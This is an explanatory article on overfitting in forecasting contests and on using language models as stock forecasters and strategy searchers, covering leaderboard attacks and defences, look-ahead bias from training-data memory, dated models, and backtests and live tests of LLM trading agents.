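$$\left(1 + \max\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_m} - 1.2\right)\right)\left(1 + \tfrac{g^2}{100}\right)$$

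where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_m$ are the volatilities of the strategy and the market, and $g$ is the number of percentage points a year by which the strategy trails the market (zero if it doesn't). A strategy that trails by 10 points loses half its score.

The public leaderboard in this contest was meaningless by design, because it used the last 180 days of the training data and an entrant could get a very high score by looking up the answers. Public rankings had no bearing on the live ranking, which ran until 16 June 2026 according to the contest tracker CLIST.

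The live ranking is a fair test, but it still mostly reflects luck. An annualised Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of 1.4. Suppose 1,000 entrants have no skill, and their returns each have a correlation of 0.8 with the market but are otherwise independent. The luckiest entrant would have a Sharpe ratio about 2.8 higher than the average entrant's.

Prizes for rank also distort entrants' behaviour. *M6*, another forecasting contest, included an investment challenge, and *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024) shows that a team without skill can improve its chance of winning by choosing positions in response to the current ranking. A team far behind near the end gains little from a sensible portfolio and needs one that differs from the leaders', so that it overtakes them if their bets go wrong.

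### How a leaderboard is overfitted

An entrant with no data could submit 100 lists of coin flips to a leaderboard that scores up-or-down forecasts on 1,000 hidden outcomes. About half of the lists would score above 50 per cent. The entrant could keep those, reverse every forecast in the others, and then take the majority forecast for each outcome. The 100 lists would then be right about 51.3 per cent of the time on average, but the majority forecast would be right on about 60 per cent of the hidden outcomes and half of any new ones.

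Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack like this in 2015. It works because each score reveals a little about the hidden outcomes, and that information accumulates over many submissions. The false gain grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of submissions to outcomes. Honest entrants produce the same kind of false gain more slowly when they keep only the changes that raised their score.

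Blum and Hardt propose the Ladder, a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In the example, each score has a standard error of 1.6 points. With a margin of 3 points and a starting score of 50 per cent, about three in a hundred lists of coin flips would register. After the first success, the next list would have to reach about 56 per cent, which almost never happens by luck. The entrant cannot tell which of the other lists were slightly better than chance, so cannot pick them out and combine them. Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard's error then grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions. In a version that needs no tuning, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the previous best.

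Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a related method the same year, the reusable holdout, for researchers who keep returning to the same test data:

1. The researcher asks a question, such as how well a feature correlates with the outcome.
2. A program computes the answer on the training data and on the holdout.
3. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, so the researcher learns almost nothing about the holdout.
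4. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with some random noise added, and charges this to a fixed budget.

They tested the reusable holdout on 10,000 random features and random labels, with 10,000 observations in the holdout. The researcher kept features whose correlation with the label was noticeable and had the same sign in both the training data and the holdout. About 500 features pass this filter by luck. Each has a holdout correlation of only about 0.015, but a rule that added up 500 of them was right on 63 per cent of an ordinary holdout, when its true accuracy was 50 per cent. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed near 50 per cent.

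Leaderboards may leak less in practice than these examples suggest. In a 2019 study, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little overfitting. But most of those contests had strong signals, and their two test sets usually came from the same data. A market contest has neither advantage. The Sharpe ratio on Hull Tactical's 180 days has a standard error of about 1.2, so a Ladder margin wide enough to exclude luck would also hide most real improvements. Neither method protects against drift, which only later data can reveal.

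### What entrants found to help

Entrants' advice is subject to selection bias, since people mostly write about contests they did well in. In *Numerai*, kenfus (2025), who finished the 2025 season 24th overall, says the biggest gains came from fixing a mismatch between how the backtest and the live program prepared the data. This is believable, and it means a poor live score doesn't always show that the model was overfitted.

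Averaging many models, as Numerai's Meta Model does, has the best support because it also worked in studies by Rapach and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues.

Numerai also advises entrants not to depend heavily on a few features, because each feature's predictive power comes and goes. The uneven decay of published predictors supports this advice. Most of the evidence for going further and neutralising forecasts against every feature comes from Numerai itself. Neutralising can also discard real signal if the features predict returns linearly.

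Checking that a model works in most eras resembles the split-sample test that *cay* failed, but an entrant who tries hundreds of models and keeps the most stable one has overfitted to the stability measure. Wang's team used time-ordered cross-validation with gaps and dropped the first 85 days of data, which guards against the leaks that Li measured.

### Returns over the next few seconds

The strength of the signal depends partly on how far ahead a model predicts. In 2022, Yacine Aït-Sahalia, Jianqing Fan, Lirong Xue and Yifeng Zhou studied about 100 of the largest US stocks, using features built from recent trades and from the prices and quantities on offer. Their models had an out-of-sample R² of around 10 per cent for returns over the next five seconds. Predictability was widespread across stocks but faded quickly at longer horizons. One reason prices are briefly predictable is that a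 large buyer may split an order into many small pieces, so the first pieces are a sign that more are coming.

With an R² of 10 per cent, a t-statistic of 2 takes only 40 independent observations, or less than four minutes of trading. A monthly signal with an R² of 1 per cent would take 33 years. Overfitting is therefore a much smaller problem at this horizon, and a researcher can test a model again on the next day's data.

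Price moves over five seconds are tiny. A trading day has 4,680 five-second intervals, so for a $100 stock with a daily volatility of 1.5 per cent, the standard deviation of a five-second return is about 0.022 per cent. The standard deviation of the forecast is about 0.007 per cent, or 0.7 cents. If the gap between the buying and selling price is one cent, a trader who buys and then sells at the quoted prices pays one cent. Only about 15 per cent of the forecasts would be large enough to cover that, before exchange fees. The average excess return on a monthly bet is dozens of times larger than the same cost.

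The need for speed limits the profit further. Aït-Sahalia and colleagues found that data delays of milliseconds make the forecasts worse, and that even an imperfect look at incoming orders makes them better. Many firms see the same signal, and the few shares on offer at the old price go to whichever reaches the exchange first.

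## Language models as forecasters and as strategy searchers

Numerai hides the names of its features so that entrants can't use what they know about the past. A large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word from an enormous collection of text, can also draw on such knowledge because that text includes years of financial news and articles about how prices moved afterwards. Its good results on past data may therefore reflect memory instead of skill.

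In 2023 Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang asked ChatGPT whether news headlines were good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. They scored the answers +1, −1 and 0, and found that the scores predicted the stock's return the next day. They used only headlines published after the model's training cutoff, so its training text could not have included the outcomes. A researcher who wants a longer sample has to include years that the training text covers.

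### Recall that looks like a forecast

On 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318 per cent. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the stock went up or down. The model assigned "up" a probability of 0.9999. If a backtest prompts this model with the Kodak headline, a correct forecast may come from later articles in its training data, which is look-ahead bias.

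Gao and colleagues turned the question into a measure. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and its lookahead propensity for a given company and date is

$$\text{LAP} = P(\text{up}) + P(\text{down})$$

The measure of the model's recall, computed for 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023, was at least 0.95 in about 23 per cent of cases and almost zero in about 42 per cent. In 2024, after the model's cutoff of December 2023, it never exceeded 0.0001. The recalled direction also predicted returns without any headline. Among the half of cases with the most recall, a confident "up" instead of "unknown" was associated with a next-day return 0.31 percentage points higher (t-statistic 3.59), while the other half showed no relation.

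To test whether this memory affects forecasts made from headlines, they regressed the next day's return on the model's headline score, LAP and the product of the two. With no recall, the return after a headline the model rated good was 0.14 points higher than after a neutral one. With full recall, the gap was 0.30 points. The average gap was 0.21 points, so about two thirds of the average effect remains without recall.

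Memory may not explain the whole difference between 0.14 and 0.30. Recall was highest in 2020, when prices moved a lot. The headline score has only three values, so "good" covers both a small contract and a loan that triples the share price, and a good headline would have predicted a larger return in a volatile year even if the model had no memory. Gao and colleagues respond that the extra effect was no longer significant in 2024, but LAP hardly varied that year, so the test had almost no chance of detecting it. The recall result without headlines is stronger evidence of memory, because a model can't infer from volatility alone which way a stock went.

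### What each remedy misses

The simplest remedy is to hide the company's name. This doesn't work well for famous events, because a headline about a loan to make Covid-19 drug ingredients identifies Kodak even without the name. Hiding the name also removes legitimate information, such as what the company sells.

The practical effect of the names is less clear. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training cutoff. But when the model was given the usual market data and had to forecast the next 20 days, real names and dates did not improve its forecasts. So a model can memorize past returns and still not use them in a particular task, and researchers have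 to test whether it does.

Testing only on data from after the cutoff removes the bias completely, but leaves little data. Gao and colleagues had one clean year and 7,568 headlines. Each new model also has a later cutoff, so the clean period is shortest for the newest models, which researchers most want to test.

A more thorough remedy is to train models on dated text. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, using only web pages collected up to that year. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To teach the models to follow instructions, the researchers made question-and-answer pairs for each model that could use only words from its year's documents and common connecting words.

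They then rated 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024. Each year's model rated the next year's headlines in the clean test, while the 2024 model rated all of them in the biased test. Each day they bought the stocks with good headlines and sold short those with bad ones, in equal amounts. They did the same with two other families of dated models, including PIT, from a team that includes Bryan Kelly and Semyon Malamud.

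| Model | Yearly Sharpe ratio, earlier text only | Yearly Sharpe ratio, later text included |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, trained to follow instructions | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| DatedGPT, basic version | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| PIT, basic version | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT, further trained | 0.86 | 1.46 |
| ChronoGPT, trained to follow instructions | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| ChronoGPT, basic version | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Training on later text raised the Sharpe ratio in five of the six pairs. For the best DatedGPT version, this bias accounts for about an eighth of the biased Sharpe ratio. Clean models differ from one another by much more than the effect of the bias, so the choice of model can matter more than whether its training text was clean.

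Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points (0.264 per cent) per standard deviation, with a t-statistic of 10.65. They regressed returns on the clean model's rating and on the difference between the biased and clean ratings, and the premium is the effect of that difference. This test is weaker than it looks because two models given the same headline will make different mistakes. A second competent model would therefore add predictive power to the first even if neither had lookahead bias. The premium should be compared with what a second clean model adds. The change in the Sharpe ratio is the better measure of the bias.

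Dated models are also small. Yan and colleagues don't intend theirs to replace the strongest commercial models, and a result for a 1.3-billion-parameter model doesn't show how much of a far larger model's performance comes from memory.

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias in LLMs*, try to correct a large model without retraining it. They train one small model on the text to forget and another on text to keep, then adjust the large model's probability for each possible next word:

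$$\hat Q \propto P \times \left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $P$ is the large model's probability, $p$ comes from the small model that has seen the unwanted later text, $q$ comes from the small model that has not, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the large model gives "up" a probability of 0.9, the small model with the later text gives it 0.8, and the small model without it gives 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected probability of "up" is 0.69. With $\alpha = 2$ it is 0.36, so the forecast changes to "down". The right strength depends on what the large model would have answered without the later text, which is unknown.

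The method made Google's Gemma model much less likely to name the real target when asked which company a firm should acquire, with almost no loss of general ability. It also removed a bias that outdated reports had caused in the model's choice of airline stocks. Neither experiment measures whether a corrected model gives an unbiased backtest of returns. Merchant and Levy warn that the correction can become unstable if the small models' likely answers are in a different format from the large model's.

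### What is left for a trader

Most of the raw predictive power remains when the model can't rely on memory. The clean DatedGPT model kept 3.20 of the original 3.65 Sharpe ratio. Llama's headline score still predicted returns in the one year after its cutoff, when returns differed by 0.44 points between good and neutral headlines (t-statistic 6.47). This gap was more than twice as large as in the earlier years, when memory could help.

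It is much less clear that anyone could have earned these returns. The clean DatedGPT portfolio made 0.73 per cent a day on average, but it replaced its holdings every day, which meant opening and closing both long and short positions. If each of the four trades cost 0.1 per cent, trading would take more than half of the profit. With about 22 headlines a day, the portfolio also held few companies, so investors could not have put much money into it.

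Look-ahead bias can also come from matching headlines to prices by calendar date, and dated models don't prevent this because it doesn't depend on their training data. The US stock market closes at 4 p.m., and companies often release news just after, so matching by date treats a headline from 4.05 p.m. as if it were available at the close. Wang tested a simple rule on 2026 data that bought a stock for one day after good earnings news and sold it short after bad news. The rule earned 0.32 per cent per trade when headlines were matched by date. It lost 0.07 per cent when it used each headline only after its publication time and traded at the next opening price. Gao and colleagues avoid this mistake by counting headlines published after 4 p.m. as the next day's news.

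Wang found that, with correct timing, GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of headlines about 56 large US companies had a rank correlation of 0.021 with the next day's return (t-statistic 2.5). But 82 per cent of the top-rated stocks changed every day, and a cost of 0.027 per cent per trade would have eliminated the profit. The larger effects in the other two studies may come partly from smaller companies, whose prices probably react to news more slowly and whose shares cost more to trade.

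A faster trader might do better. For ten heavily reported stocks, the price moved an average of 1.64 per cent in the direction of earnings news released outside trading hours, and 0.68 percentage points of this came in the first hour. A trader who bought an hour after the headline would have earned about 0.85 per cent after costs, but with a t-statistic of only 1.7, this estimate is too imprecise to show whether the profit is real.

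### Models that invent and test strategies

Language models can also write trading strategies. In a typical loop, the model proposes a rule, a program backtests it, and the model uses the result to propose a better one. This automates, for a few cents per attempt, the search that Quantopian's users did by hand.

Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, ran 53 strategy searches with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, most of them limited to 100 new strategies. The main searches covered 453 US stocks, with backtests on data from 2017 to 2021 and a final test on data from 2022 to 2025. In 37 searches, a strategy counted as a discovery only if its Sharpe ratio beat a threshold based on the deflated Sharpe ratio, which was recalculated as the number of trials grew. The other 16 searches had no such threshold. Gençay fixed the settings and the main measure of success before almost all of the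 searches.

All 16 searches without the threshold reported a strategy, while 36 of the 37 searches with it reported finding nothing. The one strategy that passed had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 on the later data (95 per cent confidence interval −0.29 to 1.54). Every other interval on later data also included zero, with or without the threshold. The table shows how the strategies from the 16 searches without the threshold performed.

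| Searches without a threshold | Model | Number | Median yearly Sharpe ratio on later data | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stocks | GPT-4.1 | 5 | −0.22 | −0.29 to 0.59 |
| US stocks | Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 0.38 | −0.08 to 0.45 |
| 39 exchange-traded funds | GPT-4.1 | 3 | −0.13 | −0.23 to −0.05 |
| US stocks, with company accounts added | GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.52 to 0.77 |

The threshold changed what the searches reported but did not help them find better strategies. The result doesn't rule out a real signal. The typical interval extended about 0.9 on either side of the estimated Sharpe ratio, so a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 would produce an interval above zero only about one time in five. Gençay did not test whether the threshold would let through a real signal planted in the data. A missed discovery is most likely in the searches with company accounts, which Gençay added after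 fixing the plan, since accounting ratios also did best in Chen and Dim's search.

Look-ahead bias can't easily explain the poor results. Both models were trained on text covering at least part of the 2022 to 2025 test period, which should have made their strategies look better.

Many of the trials in these searches were also close to repeats of earlier ones. About 100 trials amounted to only 6 to 8 independent ones by one formula and 10 to 32 by another. In the main GPT-4.1 searches, more than 60 per cent of the strategies had returns that correlated at 0.95 or more with those of an earlier strategy. For Claude, the share was a little over 40 per cent. Gençay's threshold was based on the full number of trials, which made it 0.19 to 0.36 higher in yearly Sharpe ratio than one based on the effective number of independent trials. Using the full number is probably safer, because the effective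 number badly underestimated luck in Nikolopoulos's simulations.

The threshold can also save money. Some searches stopped once the threshold had stayed at or above their best result for three trials in a row. They ended after 8 or 9 trials and cost about $0.10 instead of $1.80, and their strategies did about as well on later data as those from full searches. But a threshold computed from a search's own trials needs safeguards, because those trials can move it.

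### Re-testing published strategies

Most published language-model strategies were tested over very short periods. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists nine systems. Seven have a stated test period, and five of those were tested over a year or less. TradingAgents, one of the five, was tested on three stocks over three months.

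They first repeated the original test of FinMem, a system that gives a language model a memory of past events. Its creators had reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla from October 2022 to April 2023. The repeat test produced Sharpe ratios of 0.93 with GPT-4o mini and 0.40 with GPT-4o. Both versions beat holding Tesla, which lost money, but six months is too short to judge skill reliably from any of these numbers.

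They then ran FinMem and a similar system, FinAgent, over two decades. They used fixed rules to choose the stocks from lists that included companies that later disappeared from the market. Each system traded one stock at a time, so the Sharpe ratios in the table are averages over single stocks and are lower than a portfolio's would be. ARIMA is a standard statistical model that forecasts a series from its own past values.

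| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, randomly chosen stocks | Sharpe ratio, stocks with high past returns |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| ARIMA | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.25 | 0.03 |

The language-model systems held too little stock in rising markets and took too much risk in falling ones. FinAgent earned a higher average return than buy and hold on the second group of stocks, 14.0 against 9.9 per cent a year, but its average Sharpe ratio was much lower. The underlying models were probably trained on text about most of these two decades, so the test favoured them.

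### Trading in 2026

Wang ran the most careful recent test, though it used past market data instead of live trading. Six models traded 56 large US stocks once a week, in 91 runs over three periods: 2020, 2022, and 2 January to 11 November 2026. In the runs that hid names and dates, the models' average returns for 2026 ranged from −0.6 to 8.1 per cent. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, returned 12.1 per cent, and a simple trend-following rule returned 19.0 per cent.

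The models trailed partly because they held only 57 per cent of their money in stocks on average. After Wang adjusted their returns for market exposure, company size, growth stocks and momentum, no run had a significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3 per cent a year (95 per cent interval −4.7 to 0.1). A single run is a weak test because its alpha has a standard error of about 7.2 points a year, so detecting a true alpha of 5 per cent a year would take more than eight years. The individual trades give more evidence, ranking on average at the 54th percentile of random trades in the same sector on the same day, compared with the 50th expected without skill.

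Headlines did not help either. The agents tended to buy stocks with good news, but when Wang removed the news, their returns changed by only −0.3 points (interval −3.4 to 2.7). All six were mid-size commercial models or smaller, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

The best recent record from an account that traded in real time is in *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The account, which used simulated money, gained 34.5 per cent from 11 March to 28 August 2026, while SPY gained 14.4 per cent, but it had a larger maximum drawdown than SPY. During this period it traded on fixed fallback rules, built around momentum, instead of on the language models, which Jia and colleagues tested only by replaying past data. The record is therefore little evidence about language models. It is also weak evidence of skill, because it covers less than six months of a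 strategy that bets on recent winners, especially in a year when trend following did well.

In other live tests, the models make the trading decisions themselves. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a contest, begun on 19 November 2025, in which each agent started with $10,000 of simulated money and could trade US stocks every hour. It reports that models with strong financial knowledge often struggled to use it in live markets. Alpha Arena, run by the US laboratory Nof1, gives several models real money and publishes their profits and losses, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). In *LiveOption* (2026), a benchmark for trading options, typical returns were negative in every task.

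Models in live contests can't see future data, but the contests can't be repeated on the same days. In Wang's replays, two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was 8.7 points, so a contest that runs each model once would often rank the models in the wrong order.

The agents were much better at following instructions than at choosing stocks. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30 per cent in cash in uncertain markets, it cut the share of its portfolio in stocks in all six comparisons, by 30 percentage points on average, and its maximum drawdown fell by 9.4 points.
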